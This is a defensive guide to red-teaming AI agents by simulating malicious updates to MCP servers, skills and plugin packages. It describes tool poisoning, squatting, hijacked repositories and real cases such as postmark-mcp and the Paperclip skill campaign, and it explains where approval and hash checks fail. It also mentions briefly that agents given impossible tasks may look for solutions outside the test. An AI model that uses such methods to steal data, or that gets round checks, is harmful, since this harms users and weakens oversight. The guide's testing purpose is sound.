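# Simulating malicious plugin updates to test the supply-chain defences of AI agents

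## What an agent plugin is, what the user approves and how updates arrive

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by reading files, running commands or querying a database. Much of that software comes as plugins, which are third-party add-ons that give an agent new tools or instructions. A user or administrator normally approves a plugin once, at installation, but its publisher can keep changing it afterwards. If a later change is harmful, the agent may run it under the original approval.

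Security teams can rehearse for a malicious update by simulating one. A red team (people who attack an organisation's systems with its permission) installs a harmless plugin through the ordinary approval process. The team later replaces it with an altered version that contains a harmless marker where an attacker would put something damaging, and records whether the organisation's defences detected the change, blocked it or limited what it could affect.

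### MCP servers, skills and plugin packages

Many plugins work through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol. The client is the application, such as the code editors VS Code and Cursor, that runs the agent, connects it to plugins and asks the user for approval. Some MCP servers run on the user's computer, where the client starts them as ordinary processes. Others run on their operator's machines, and the client reaches them at a web address.

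A server publishes a definition for each tool it offers. According to the *Tools* page of the Model Context Protocol standard (2026), a definition contains a name, a plain-language description, an input schema and some optional fields, such as a display title. The input schema is a machine-readable list of the arguments the tool accepts and the values each may take. The client passes these definitions to the model, but not the code behind them.

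A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. The instructions are in a file named SKILL.md. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent judges from a skill's description that it is useful, it loads the full text into its context window, the text the model works from. The skill's sentences then act as instructions. Koc and colleagues collected 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the public registry for an agent called OpenClaw. Only about 10% of them included code files, so an update to a typical skill there changes its written instructions.

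A plugin package bundles such parts. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) gives the example of a deployment assistant. Its skill explains how a company prepares a software release and when to roll one back. Its MCP server connects the agent to the deployment platform, so the agent can check the state of a release or roll the release back. The user installs both in one step.

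### One tool call, from definition to result

The MCP standard illustrates a tool call with a weather service. With the user and the model added, the sequence runs as follows.

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns the definition of a tool named `get_weather`, with a one-line description and an input schema that requires one piece of text, the location.
2. The client places this definition in the model's context, next to the definitions of any other connected tools.
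3. The user asks about the weather in New York. The model matches the question to the description, selects `get_weather` and fills in the location.
4. The client may show the user the proposed call and ask for confirmation.
5. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the argument "New York". The server runs its code and returns a line of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies.
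6. The client adds that text to the model's context, and the model writes its answer.

The `tools/call` request identifies the tool by name and does not refer to the definition that the user or the model saw earlier. The fields that the standard lists for a definition include no version number, signature or hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's content, which changes if the content changes). Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) pointed out in *ETDI*, a proposal for securing MCP, that definitions lack any marker of authenticity or integrity, and the July 2026 text of the standard still provides none.

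Where the server's code runs determines what it can do in step 5. A remote server receives the arguments and any account access the user has granted it. A local process usually has the same access as the user. In an August 2026 guide to plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the software company Red Hat warned that no part of such a plugin runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that would isolate it from the rest of the machine. A script bundled with a weather skill can therefore read any cloud credentials that the user can read.

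### What an approval covers

The user may approve a whole plugin at installation, a tool on its first use, or a single call just before it runs. The Model Context Protocol standard recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, that clients make clear which tools the model can use, and that they show a tool's inputs before calling the server. These are all "should" clauses, so a client can omit them and still comply with the standard. Even a client that follows them all shows the user a name, a description and some arguments, but not the tool's code.

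Installation is the broadest and vaguest of these approvals. In Claude Code, the user types a command naming a plugin and its marketplace, and a settings file then records the plugin as enabled, according to Anthropic's documentation. From then on, any MCP servers inside the plugin start automatically, and their tools appear among the agent's ordinary tools. Red Hat describes how a skill can then invoke a command that calls a script, which contacts a server. The user is asked only whether to install the plugin and does not approve these steps separately.

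Tool approvals have a similar weakness. Bhatt and colleagues describe clients that ask for permission when a user first encounters a tool, then recognise the tool by its name or identifier. Such clients typically do not fetch the complete definition again before each call and compare it with what the user approved, so the definition can change without a new prompt if the name stays the same. This description covers typical clients in 2025, and under the protocol each client's developers decide how to handle approvals. A red team therefore has to establish how its own client behaves before it can interpret a result.

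### How an update arrives

New plugin content can reach an agent by at least four routes, and they differ in how much the user has to do.

Reinstallation requires the most action from the user. Developers often request a package by a floating label such as "latest" rather than by an exact version number. Apollo GraphQL's *The Rover plugin Command*, the manual for a developer tool that can install Apollo's MCP server, explains that "latest" resolves to the newest release at the moment of installation. Two colleagues who run the same command a week apart may therefore receive different versions, unless they share a lockfile, which records the version the tool chose. Red Hat describes a looser arrangement for Claude Code plugins, in which a user who runs the install command again receives whatever is on the default branch of the publisher's repository at that moment. A malicious commit to that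 branch therefore reaches everyone who installs the plugin after it.

Background updates install without any action from the user. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* lists automatic updates and version tracking among the functions of a plugin marketplace. Automatic updates quickly deliver security fixes to people who would never install them by hand, but they deliver harmful releases just as quickly.

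Under the MCP standard, a server's tool list can also change while the agent is working. A server that supports change notices should send one to each subscribed client, which then requests the list again. These notices are of limited use as a defence, because an attacker who controls the server can choose not to send them.

The operator of a remote server can change the program behind a tool without changing the tool list or anything on the user's machine. Red Hat points out that such a change needs no commit to the plugin's repository, so it bypasses code review and doesn't trigger automated tests. The plugin package contains only the server's address, so a security team can't detect the change by inspecting the package's files.

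Local servers can have a similar problem. In the Agent Plugins format, the command that starts a server may be the bare name of a program installed elsewhere on the machine. One example in the Agent Plugins specification uses `npx`, a launcher that can download a package from the public npm registry when it runs. The server program can then change while the plugin folder stays the same.

### Versions and integrity in Agent Plugins 1.0

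Agent Plugins 1.0 is an open standard for packaging skills and MCP servers so that one package works in several clients. GitHub published it on 6 August 2026 with AWS, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel, and Google joined as a core maintainer the same day, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). At launch, Kirschner, a core maintainer, listed VS Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Kiro as compatible clients.

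A package in this format is a directory with a manifest at its top level, a file named `plugin.json` that describes the package. Skills go in a fixed folder, and a file named `mcp.json` contains the settings for starting or connecting to each MCP server. The manifest's only required fields are the plugin's name and an identifier for the edition of the standard it follows. A version number is optional, but if the publisher supplies one, clients may use it to decide whether an update is available and whether a stored copy is out of date.

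The publisher writes the version number, and nothing in the format ties it to the content of the package, so a publisher can change every file and leave the number alone. Under the standard, nobody may reassign a published schema identifier to different contents, but there is no such rule for plugin versions.

The manifest also has no field for a hash or a signature. It allows only ten top-level fields, including those for the author, the licence and search keywords. If a publisher added a field for a hash, clients would have to report it and then ignore it. A client's developers could define a hash in the area reserved for client-specific data, but other clients would ignore it.

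These omissions were deliberate. Kirschner places updates, approval flows, sandboxing, provenance (evidence of where a package came from) and signatures outside the portable format, and the Agent Plugins guide for client developers likewise prescribes no permission prompts or trust policy. A fair argument for this is that client makers can agree on a folder layout much sooner than on a security model. However, a defender can't infer how a client handles updates from its support for Agent Plugins 1.0. One client could show a prompt before installing an altered package while another installs the same package silently, so an organisation that uses two clients has to test both.

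Under the standard, each installed plugin that runs a local server gets a private data folder, which the client must preserve when it updates the plugin. The standard suggests keeping installed dependencies and generated code there. Anything a harmful version writes to the folder may therefore remain after an administrator restores the earlier version.

### Malicious updates, tool poisoning and squatting

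A malicious update, which the MCP security literature calls a rug pull, is a harmful change to a plugin after someone has approved it. Bhatt and colleagues define a rug pull as a malicious change to an approved tool's functions, data access or permission needs that does not trigger a new request for consent. Their example is a tool that sets a new desktop wallpaper each day. The user approves version 1.0, which requests permission to use the internet and change the wallpaper. Weeks later the provider, or an intruder on the provider's server, alters the tool so that it also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads what it finds. The tool is still labelled version 1.0, so the client does not ask the user to approve it again.

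Tool poisoning is one of two attacks easily confused with a malicious update. It means putting harmful text in a tool definition to steer the model that reads it. If the text is there at installation, a careful first review could find it. If an update adds it later, the attack is both tool poisoning and a malicious update. The wallpaper tool involves no poisoning, because its definition never changes.

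Squatting means offering a lookalike plugin under a name similar to a trusted one's. Unlike the victim of a malicious update, who chose the right plugin, the user approves the wrong one from the start. Checking the publisher's identity helps against squatting but does little against a publisher who turns hostile or loses control of an account. Usage varies between authors. Bhatt and colleagues, for example, use "tool poisoning" for a tool that impersonates a trusted one, which is closer to squatting.

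Malicious updates are older than MCP. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa let outside developers publish voice skills, and the code behind a skill can run on the developer's own servers. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 Alexa skills that identified poor vetting and changes to this code after approval as weaknesses. After such a change, users were talking to a program the store had not reviewed. By 2025 security researchers were calling the same tactic in MCP a "rug pull". It could do more harm by then, because a coding agent can run commands on its user's computer.

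In the wallpaper example, after the provider alters the server, the client connects to it, something calls the tool, the code opens a folder it has never needed before, and the documents leave the machine. A simulation reproduces this sequence with a harmless marker in place of the stolen files, to test whether any defence acts between the change and the harm.

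## What a malicious update can change, and where the change is visible

In the wallpaper example, the provider changed only the code on its server. A harmful update can also change the text the model reads, the tools the plugin offers, a software library it uses or a web page its instructions refer to. These changes leave traces in different places, so a defence that catches one may be unable to detect another.

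An invented plugin called Expenses, which helps employees claim travel costs, can illustrate every kind of change. Its skill explains the rules and directs the agent to a public web page that lists daily allowances. A local MCP server offers a tool named `convert_currency`, which uses a third-party library for rounding. The publisher runs a remote MCP server that offers another tool, `submit_claim`. An administrator has approved version 1.0. In the altered versions below, the harmless marker is usually a canary, which is a fake credential, file or address that no legitimate plugin would need to use.

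A defender can look for a change in five places:

- The registry record is what a registry or marketplace publishes about the plugin, such as its owner, version number and source address.
- The package files are the ones the publisher ships to the user's machine, including skill text and the code of local servers.
- The tool list is the set of definitions that a server returns to the client.
- Network traffic covers the addresses that the client, the agent and local servers contact and, where the defender can decrypt it, what they send.
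- Effects are what the plugin causes when it runs, such as an opened file or a sent email.

### Changes to the text the model reads

Suppose version 1.1 of Expenses adds a sentence to the description of `convert_currency` that directs the model to open a canary file before each conversion. The tool's code stays the same and still converts euros to dollars correctly. If the model follows the sentence, it opens the file with another tool, which the user approved for a different purpose. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, points out that the protocol does not check this text and that the text is invisible to most monitoring systems. A client can still detect the change by comparing the new definition with a saved copy of the approved one. That comparison would miss new wording in the Expenses skill, because a skill's text is in the package files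 and never appears in a tool list.

A changed input schema alters what the model sends. Version 1.1 could keep every description unchanged but add an argument for supporting notes to `submit_claim`. The model would fill it from its context, perhaps including a canary password, and the client would send the result to the publisher's server in an ordinary call. Shen and colleagues add that a schema can also describe each argument, and that the model reads these descriptions too. A check limited to the tool's main description would therefore miss harmful text in an argument's description.

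An update can also add a tool. If Expenses gains one that reads every receipt in a folder, its two existing tool definitions stay the same, so a client that rechecks only the approved tools finds no difference. To detect the new tool, the client has to compare the whole list of tools. A client that asks for approval on each tool's first use will prompt the user about the new one, but a client that asked only at installation may not. Honest publishers add tools too, so an added tool doesn't by itself show that the update is malicious.

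### Changes to the software behind the tools

An update can change a tool's code without changing its definition. In a test of this kind, the new `convert_currency` returns the right amount but also reads a canary credential from the user's disk. Because the server is local, anyone can find the change by comparing the package files with those of version 1.0.

The best-known real case is postmark-mcp, a package on the npm registry that let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. The security company Koi reported that fifteen versions worked as advertised, and that the only change it found in the next, version 1.0.16, was an added line that blind-copied every outgoing email to the developer. A comparison of tool lists would therefore have shown no difference. A filter for connections to unfamiliar machines would probably have missed the change too, since a blind copy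 only adds a recipient to an email the tool was supposed to send. The change was visible in the package's code and in the email logs, which Koi advised users to search for the developer's address. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but installed copies kept working and copying mail to him.

Koi presents the package as part of developers' daily work, but the reported dates do not fit that well. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package's publication to 15 September 2025 and the harmful version to 17 September. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives the same date for the harmful version, 1.0.16. By these dates, the package was harmless for two days. Koi's report followed on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's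 *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, so the harmful version was public for about a week before the warning.

The download figures are more reliable than the estimate of harm. Koi gave 1,500 downloads a week and ThaiCERT more than 1,643 in total, which is plausible for a package that was online for about ten days. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day by assuming that 20% of the weekly downloads were in active use, that each of those 300 was a separate organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi calls this a guess, and it sells a product that blocks such packages. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025), an advisory from another security vendor, appeared a day after Koi's report and credits Koi's researcher with the finding, so it adds little independent support.

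The case also involved squatting. Koi says the developer took the code from Postmark's official repository and published it on npm under the same name. A user who had checked the publisher at installation could have avoided the package before any harmful update existed.

A dependency can change without any action by the plugin's publisher. If the maintainer of the rounding library releases a harmful version, and Expenses requests the library by a floating label, the next installation or restart may fetch the new code. The Expenses repository and version number stay the same, so a team that reviews only the plugin's source will miss the change. It is visible in the library's registry record, in the installed copy and in the lockfile, if there is one.

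The publisher can also alter the program at a remote endpoint, for instance so that `submit_claim` forwards each claim to a third party. The forwarding happens outside the user's network, so a defender can notice it only if the server's answers change or if someone later uses canary data from a claim. Moving the server to a new address would be much easier to catch, because the address is in the plugin's settings and in the network logs.

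### Changes outside the plugin

The Expenses skill directs the agent to a public page of daily allowances. Anyone who can edit that page can add instructions to it after the administrator has approved the skill. The security company AIR did this with a harmless test skill, which Hoppe (2026) examines in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*. The files in the package don't change, so they still match their hashes. The Hacker News (2026) advises defenders to vet what a skill points to as well as what it contains, and to check again when anything changes. Rechecking is hard because nobody notifies the defender when an outside page changes. The defender has to fetch the page regularly and compare it with the earlier copy, and even this can miss a change, because an attacker's server can return different text to different visitors.

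*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) distinguishes attackers who plant instructions in data from supply-chain attackers, who publish or alter servers. An attacker who changes a page that an approved plugin tells the agent to read falls between the two groups. The attacker changes only data, but the agent reads that data because the plugin tells it to.

Control of the repository can also pass to someone else through a sale, a stolen account or a lapsed account name, and the files may not change when it does. CraftedSignal's *Agent Skill Marketplace Supply Chain Attack via GitHub Account Hijacking* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit a lapsed name. Some marketplaces store only a link to a skill's GitHub repository. If the owner renames the account, the old username becomes free, and an attacker can register it and recreate the repository at the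 old address. The marketplace entry looks the same but now leads to the attacker's files.

Registries offer limited help against malicious updates. Errico and colleagues note that the MCP registry admits a server once the publisher proves control of a GitHub repository or a web domain, without reviewing the code or scanning it for malware. Someone who has taken over the repository can supply that proof as easily as the original owner.

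The takeover mechanism is well established, but the largest figure for its scale comes from a vendor, AIR, which sells a plugin marketplace and a filtering product. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* reports that AIR's research on what it calls SkillJacking found 925 skills in active use that had been taken from their original maintainers and reached 134,000 agents. The article also says that AIR "demonstrated" this kind of takeover, so it is unclear how many of the 925 were taken by attackers and how many by AIR to prove that a takeover was possible. It attributes the numbers to AIR and describes no independent check. The Hacker News had already urged scepticism about the reach that AIR claimed for its test skill.

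### Several changes in one campaign

Real attackers combine these changes. In August 2026 the security company Zenity Labs described a campaign on skills.sh, a public registry of skills run by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that someone copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name on 2 July. The copy included Paperclip's skills, and the plugin then changed in stages:

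- On 5 July, skills.sh showed the first installs. The skill files were still unchanged copies of the originals.
- On 6 July, harmful code entered the server program in the same repository. The skill files remained clean.
- On 11 July, a new setup guide appeared in seven places in the repository. It instructed agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server.
- On 30 July, the attacker added an installation step that ran the downloader automatically.
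- On 2 August, Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

The downloaded program collected login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to the attacker. It was stored outside the skill files, and the guide contained only its download address, so the attacker could change the program at any time without editing a skill. The main skill files described legitimate tasks and referred the agent to the guide when it needed to set up Paperclip. A reviewer who read only those main files would have found nothing harmful.

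The same attacker published two packages on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Amazon Inspector, a scanning service, and researcher Kamil Mańkowski reported the first in under two hours, and Mańkowski reported the second within an hour. Their reports independently confirm part of the campaign. The harmful skills, however, stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks. One of the PyPI packages was in practice a dependency, because a skill included an instruction to install it.

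By 2 August the registry's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs across the Paperclip family. Zenity stresses that this total does not count unique users. Several of the skills showed almost 300,000 installs each, and they shared a repository and referred to one another, so a person who installed the whole set would be counted several times. Zenity saw the credential theft happen when it ran the skills in its own test environment, but it says it does not know how many people lost credentials. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* repeats the 1.7 million figure with the same caveat about unique users and adds no count of its own.

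An archived page from 11 July, the day the skills became harmful, showed 46,600 installs across six of them. Most of the 1.7 million installs therefore probably came later, from people who installed a skill that was already harmful. They relied on the good reputation the listing had gained while the skills were clean. A simulated update tests a different group, the people who approved the clean version and might receive the harmful one afterwards. Zenity does not report how many of those people there were.

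### Gradual change

An attacker can also spread a change over several releases, each of which looks harmless. In Expenses, version 1.1 adds an optional argument for receipts to `submit_claim`. Version 1.2 edits the skill so that the agent attaches the whole trip folder, in case the employee forgets a receipt. In version 1.3, the publisher moves the attachments to another company's storage. After all three updates, the whole folder, including any canary in it, goes to a company that nobody approved.

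Reviewers who compare each release only with the one before it can easily miss this. Suppose they score every difference from 0 to 10 and stop any release that scores above 5. Three successive releases that score 2, 3 and 3 all pass, although the last may differ from version 1.0 by as much as 8. Comparing each release with the last version someone reviewed in full would measure the accumulated change, but it would give reviewers more differences to read. It would not reveal the storage move in version 1.3, which happens on the publisher's machines.

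Neither real case followed this pattern. The developer of postmark-mcp made one harmful change in a single release. The Paperclip clone changed in stages, but its 6 July code was already harmful by itself. A red team that wants to test gradual change has to build the sequence from scratch.

### How MCP-38 classifies these changes

Defenders often report tests against a standard list of threats, and MCP-38 is the most detailed list for MCP. Shen and colleagues searched the MCP standard for ways it could fail, compared the results with existing security frameworks, and kept only threats that someone had carried out in a laboratory or in real use. They sorted the remaining 38 threats into five groups by the type of countermeasure each one needs. The groups cover manipulated tool text, injected instructions, identity and supply chain, access control, and data theft or wasted resources.

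In the MCP-38 list, a malicious update is entry MCP-16, "Rug Pull / Dynamic Behavior Change", in the identity and supply-chain group. MCP-16 describes when a change occurs (after the first audit), while other entries describe what the attacker alters or what harm follows, so one test can match several entries. The altered description in Expenses 1.1, for example, counts as both a malicious update and manipulated tool text. New instructions on the allowances page fit the group for injected instructions. If a canary credential leaves the machine, the test also belongs in the data-theft group. Shen and colleagues criticise an older list, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, because MCP-16 matches several of its categories but none exactly. A red team that uses MCP-38 has a milder form of the same problem.

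The taxonomy's MCP-16 category is also too broad for this purpose. It covers both a new description, which a client can compare with the old one, and new code on a remote server, which a client cannot compare with the old code, although Shen and colleagues split other threats in two when their variants needed different countermeasures. The countermeasures they propose for the group include signed definitions and packages identified by their hash. A signature shows who published a release, but the developer of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16 himself. A hash would have shown that the package had changed, but not that the change was harmful. A test report should therefore state what changed in the plugin and give the MCP-38 number as a secondary label.

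### Where each change is visible

The table below lists where a defender can see each kind of change. "If declared" means the registry shows a new version number only if the publisher supplies one.

| What changes | Registry record | Package files | Tool list | Network traffic | Effects | Defence with the information to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description or skill text | If declared | Yes for skills and local servers; no for remote servers | Yes for tools; no for skills | The new definition, if the server is remote | Only if the model follows the new text | Comparison with the approved definition; hash of the skill files |
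| Input schema | If declared | Yes for local servers; no for remote servers | Yes | Extra data in calls to a remote server | Arguments contain data the task does not need | Comparison with the approved definition; check on arguments |
| Added tool | If declared | Yes for local servers; no for remote servers | Yes | Calls to the new tool, if the server is remote | Once the agent calls it | Comparison of the whole tool list; list of permitted tools |
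| Local code behind an unchanged definition | If declared | Yes | No | Only if the code sends something new | Yes | File hash; code scan; behaviour monitoring |
| Dependency | In the library's record only | Only if the plugin bundles the library or a lockfile | No | Only if the code sends something new | Yes | Hashes of installed libraries; dependency scan; behaviour monitoring |
| Program behind a remote endpoint | No | No | No, if the definition stays the same | Requests and answers, but not what the server does with them | Only those that reach the defender's systems | Checks on answers; canary data |
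| Outside content | No | Only the address | No | The download, and its text if the defender records it | Only if the agent follows it | Checks on fetched content; behaviour monitoring |
| Control of the repository | Only if the owner's name changes | No | No | No | None until new content arrives | Check on the publisher's identity and account history |

An entry in the last column means that the defence receives the relevant information, but it may not raise an alarm. For example, a code scanner reads the extra line in postmark-mcp but may still classify it as normal for an email tool. The table therefore gives an upper limit on what each defence can detect, and a simulation measures how much it detects in practice.

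The table therefore determines which changes a simulation must include. Suppose a red team alters the program behind `submit_claim`, and the organisation's file-hash check raises no alarm. No file that the check covers has changed, so the team should record the check as not applicable. If the team recorded a miss, the organisation might replace a hash check that works well on local code. The finding is either that no defence in use covers that row of the table, or that the defence meant to cover it raised no alarm.

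A team can also credit the wrong defence. If Expenses 1.1 changes both the description and the local code of `convert_currency`, and the client asks the administrator to approve it again, the new description alone may have caused the prompt. The team still doesn't know whether the client would react to a change only in the code, as in the postmark-mcp case, so it needs a separate update in which only the code differs. A client may also react only to a new version number, so at least one test should change the content and keep the number, where the update route allows it.

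An organisation doesn't need to test every row. One that allows only local servers with bundled libraries can leave out the remote endpoint. But a skill with no code can still send the agent to an outside page, and any plugin's repository can be transferred to a new owner. To test a change of control, the team has to transfer its own test repository to another account before publishing the altered version, because an identity check has no change to detect if the update comes from the original account.

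## Designing the simulation

Red teams already treat supply-chain attacks on AI agents as a distinct threat. The Cloud Security Alliance's guide to red teaming AI agents (Huang, 2025) includes supply-chain and dependency attacks as one of its twelve test categories. Microsoft (2026) added compromised plugins and MCP servers to its list of agent failures after twelve months of red-team work.

An invented calendar plugin called Meetings illustrates the design. Its local MCP server offers a `create_event` tool, which takes a title, a time and a list of attendees. Version 1.1 adds an optional forwarding address and emails a copy of each new entry to it. An executive's assistant might welcome that feature, but an attacker could use it to read a company's calendar. In the test, the copies go to a local sink, a program on the test network that receives and stores mail without delivering it.

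### State the defence and the expected response

The team begins by writing down which defence it is testing, what that defence should do and when. For Meetings, the statement could be "After the input schema of `create_event` changes, the client refuses to call the tool until an administrator approves the new definition." The defence fails if a call with a forwarding address reaches the server before that approval. A team that decides this afterwards can easily count a partial response as a success, such as when the client announces that Meetings has a new version and then runs it anyway.

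The result to expect depends on how the organisation's own client handles approvals, which a simple experiment can reveal. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) describes a test server with a harmless tool that deletes a note from a list in memory. The researchers gave each client the same task under its default settings and read the outcome from the server's log. When the only safeguard was an annotation in the tool's definition, the coding agent Opencode and four developer toolkits deleted the note without asking for approval. The coding agents Crush and Codex CLI asked the user first, and the server received no call if the user refused.

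That experiment covered ordinary calls and no updates, but it shows how an update test can mislead. A client that prompts the user before every call will also do so after Meetings changes, so the prompt is evidence that the client detected the change only if it differs from the prompts for version 1.0.

### Build and approve the baseline version

The team should write its own plugin, because it can't control changes to someone else's. Third-party servers can also stop working. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) monitored remote MCP servers found through Smithery, a hosting platform, and the share in working order fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over twelve weeks. Version 1.0 of Meetings should include fixed copies of its dependencies, so that the plugin changes only when the team changes it.

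Meetings should be hosted in a private registry that only the test machines can reach. In a public registry, strangers could install it, and so could security companies' scanners, some of which run new packages automatically. A private registry is less realistic because it lacks install counts, established publishers and the checks that a public marketplace may run. An organisation that relies on a marketplace's checks should record them as untested, or ask the marketplace's operator for permission to test them.

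An administrator then approves version 1.0 through the usual process, using the organisation's everyday client settings. If the team instead copies the plugin into a settings file by hand, the client may not create the approval record that a later check depends on.

The team then uses the plugin normally for a while. Test accounts create ordinary meetings, so the client stores its approvals and any behaviour monitoring builds a baseline of what the plugin usually does. If a monitor needs a week of data, this period should last a week, or the team will be testing the monitor in a condition its makers never intended. Before the update, the team saves the package's hash, the full tool list, the lockfile, the client's version and settings, and the name of the model.

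### Release a version that differs in one respect

Version 1.1 adds a forwarding address argument to the definition of `create_event`, with the sink's address as its default value. The team can confine the edit to the definition by putting the forwarding code in version 1.0 and leaving it unused until the definition offers the new argument. This is slightly unrealistic, because a careful reviewer of version 1.0 could find the dormant function. Even this single edit changes both the tool list, where the new argument appears, and the hash of the package.

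Testing one change at a time takes longer but shows which change caused the response. To test a new description, a new schema, new code and a new server address, a team needs four altered versions if it tests each change separately and fifteen if it tests every combination. Few teams have time for fifteen, and the four separate tests are enough to answer most questions about individual defences. The team can then add one version that combines several changes, as the attacker in the Paperclip campaign did. This version shows whether the defences together stop a realistic attack, but not which defence stopped it.

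### Choose when the update arrives

An update between sessions is the easiest kind to repeat. The team closes the client, publishes version 1.1 and starts the client again. This matches a common setup. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes server settings that make the client fetch and install the latest package at every launch. This kind of update is also the easiest to defend against, because the client has to load the tool list at launch anyway and can compare it with a saved copy.

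The server replaces its tool list while the agent is working. A client that checks definitions only at launch will miss the change. But if the client requested the list just before the change, it may keep using the old definition for the rest of the session, and the team may mistake this for a successful defence. The team therefore has to log when the change happens and every later `tools/list` request.

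A background update is the most realistic test. The team leaves automatic updates on, publishes version 1.1 and waits. The test then includes the update service, the delay before each machine receives the new version, and the chance that nobody is watching when it arrives. However, the wait may last hours, and the client may also update in that time, making it hard to tell which update affected the result. Freezing the client's version prevents this but makes the test less like daily work.

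### Choose a scripted planner or a live model

A scripted planner is a short program that takes the model's place and makes a fixed series of tool calls. For Meetings, it creates three ordinary events and then one canary event, always with the forwarding address filled in. Every run presents the client with the same dangerous call, so if two runs end differently, the cause is in the client or the other defences. A script can't show whether a real model would fill in the address, and it can't test a defence that relies on the model to refuse.

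Using a live model answers those questions, but the results vary. Huang warns that an agent's outputs and actions can vary even when its inputs are identical. In one set of runs in *When Neither Side Confirms*, planted text directed models to delete a note on a server that required a confirmation flag, but the text did not mention the flag. The models often supplied it themselves, and 127 of 169 attempted deletions succeeded. A single run could therefore have shown either success or failure. The choice of toolkit mattered less. Across four toolkits with 240 runs each, the planted deletion succeeded in 105 to 126 runs per toolkit (44% to 53%).

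The same problem could mislead a team testing Meetings. Suppose a model fills in the forwarding address in half of all runs. The chance that it leaves the address blank three times in a row is one in eight, so a team that stops after three runs could conclude that a defence worked when it did nothing. A live model can also fail at the task. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary changes to tools lowered task performance by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If no copy of the meeting reaches the sink, the team has to check whether the agent created the meeting at all.

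It makes sense to start with the scripted planner, which establishes how the client behaves. The team can then repeat the test many times with a live model and report the number of runs with the result.

### Decide whether to warn the staff

An administrator who knows a test is under way will read the new definition of `create_event` more carefully than usual. A test with warned staff can show whether the prompt contains enough information for a good decision, but it will overestimate how often people make one. Warning staff doesn't affect a hash check or a network filter, so a team can test those defences openly.

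Staff who haven't been warned respond as they would on a normal day, but they may also treat the attack as real and wipe machines, call customers or report the plugin's publisher to the police. At least one person who receives security reports therefore has to know about the exercise and be able to end it. A compromise is to tell all staff that an exercise will take place within the next three months, without giving the date. This makes the test slightly less of a surprise but avoids much of the resentment that secret tests cause. The team should also record responses by role, not by name, because when an administrator approves version 1.1, the cause is usually a weak prompt or a rushed process.

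### Record the response, then roll back

The team needs records, timestamped by synchronised clocks, from the client, the plugin's server, the sink, the network and the people involved. The server's log shows whether a call reached it, and the sink shows whether data arrived there. The model's own summary is weaker evidence, since it can mention creating a meeting but omit the copy.

A fixed list of signals makes runs easier to compare. *MCPShield* (2026), a proposed defence for agents that use MCP, limits its drift reports to eleven:

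- a changed manifest or a changed number of tools
- a new domain or a connection to a new IP address
- a shift in outputs or a jump in errors
- a written file, a started process or a read of a sensitive file
- a request for an API key, or an instruction in a tool's output

*MCPShield* treats some of these signals, such as a new domain, as possibly harmless. A team testing Meetings would predict that version 1.1 will produce a changed definition and a connection to the sink. If the log also shows that the plugin wrote a file, the update did more than the team intended, and they have to fix the update and rerun the test.

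The test includes a rollback because defenders also need to be able to recover from a malicious update. The administrator removes version 1.1 and restores version 1.0. The team then creates another canary meeting and checks that nothing new reaches the sink. It should also check whether the client has kept an approval of version 1.1 and whether anything remains in the plugin's data folder, which survives an update under the Agent Plugins standard. The version number alone isn't enough to confirm the rollback. In *ProbeID* (2026), a study of whether an MCP tool still behaves like the one a user approved, the researchers had to reinstall four servers. They used the exact versions on record, but three tools still behaved differently afterwards. One possible cause is a dependency that the version record didn't cover. Comparing the restored files with the saved hash, and some answers with saved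 ones, would reveal such a difference.

### Run the control arms

An empty sink could mean that the defence worked, the sink was broken, the model left the address blank or the update never arrived. To tell these apart, the team runs the test in several arms, which are parallel runs that differ in one condition.

| Arm | Update | Defence under test | Expected result for Meetings | What another result suggests |
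|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1.0 to 1.1 | On | The client blocks the call and the sink stays empty | The defence missed the change |
| No defence | 1.0 to 1.1 | Off | A copy of the canary meeting reaches the sink | The test can't produce the harm, so an empty sink proves nothing |
| No change | 1.0 reinstalled | On | No new alert | Something other than the update causes alerts |
| Benign update | 1.0 to a harmless new version | On | The response that the organisation's policy requires | The defence raises false alarms, or the policy is unclear |

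The team should run the no-defence arm first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly asks outside evaluators to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it, because an agent with an impossible task may look for a solution outside the test. For a simulated update, this check also shows that the harm can occur without defences, so the main test can show whether the defences prevent it. If several defences could stop the update, the team switches all of them off for the first run, then switches them on one at a time.

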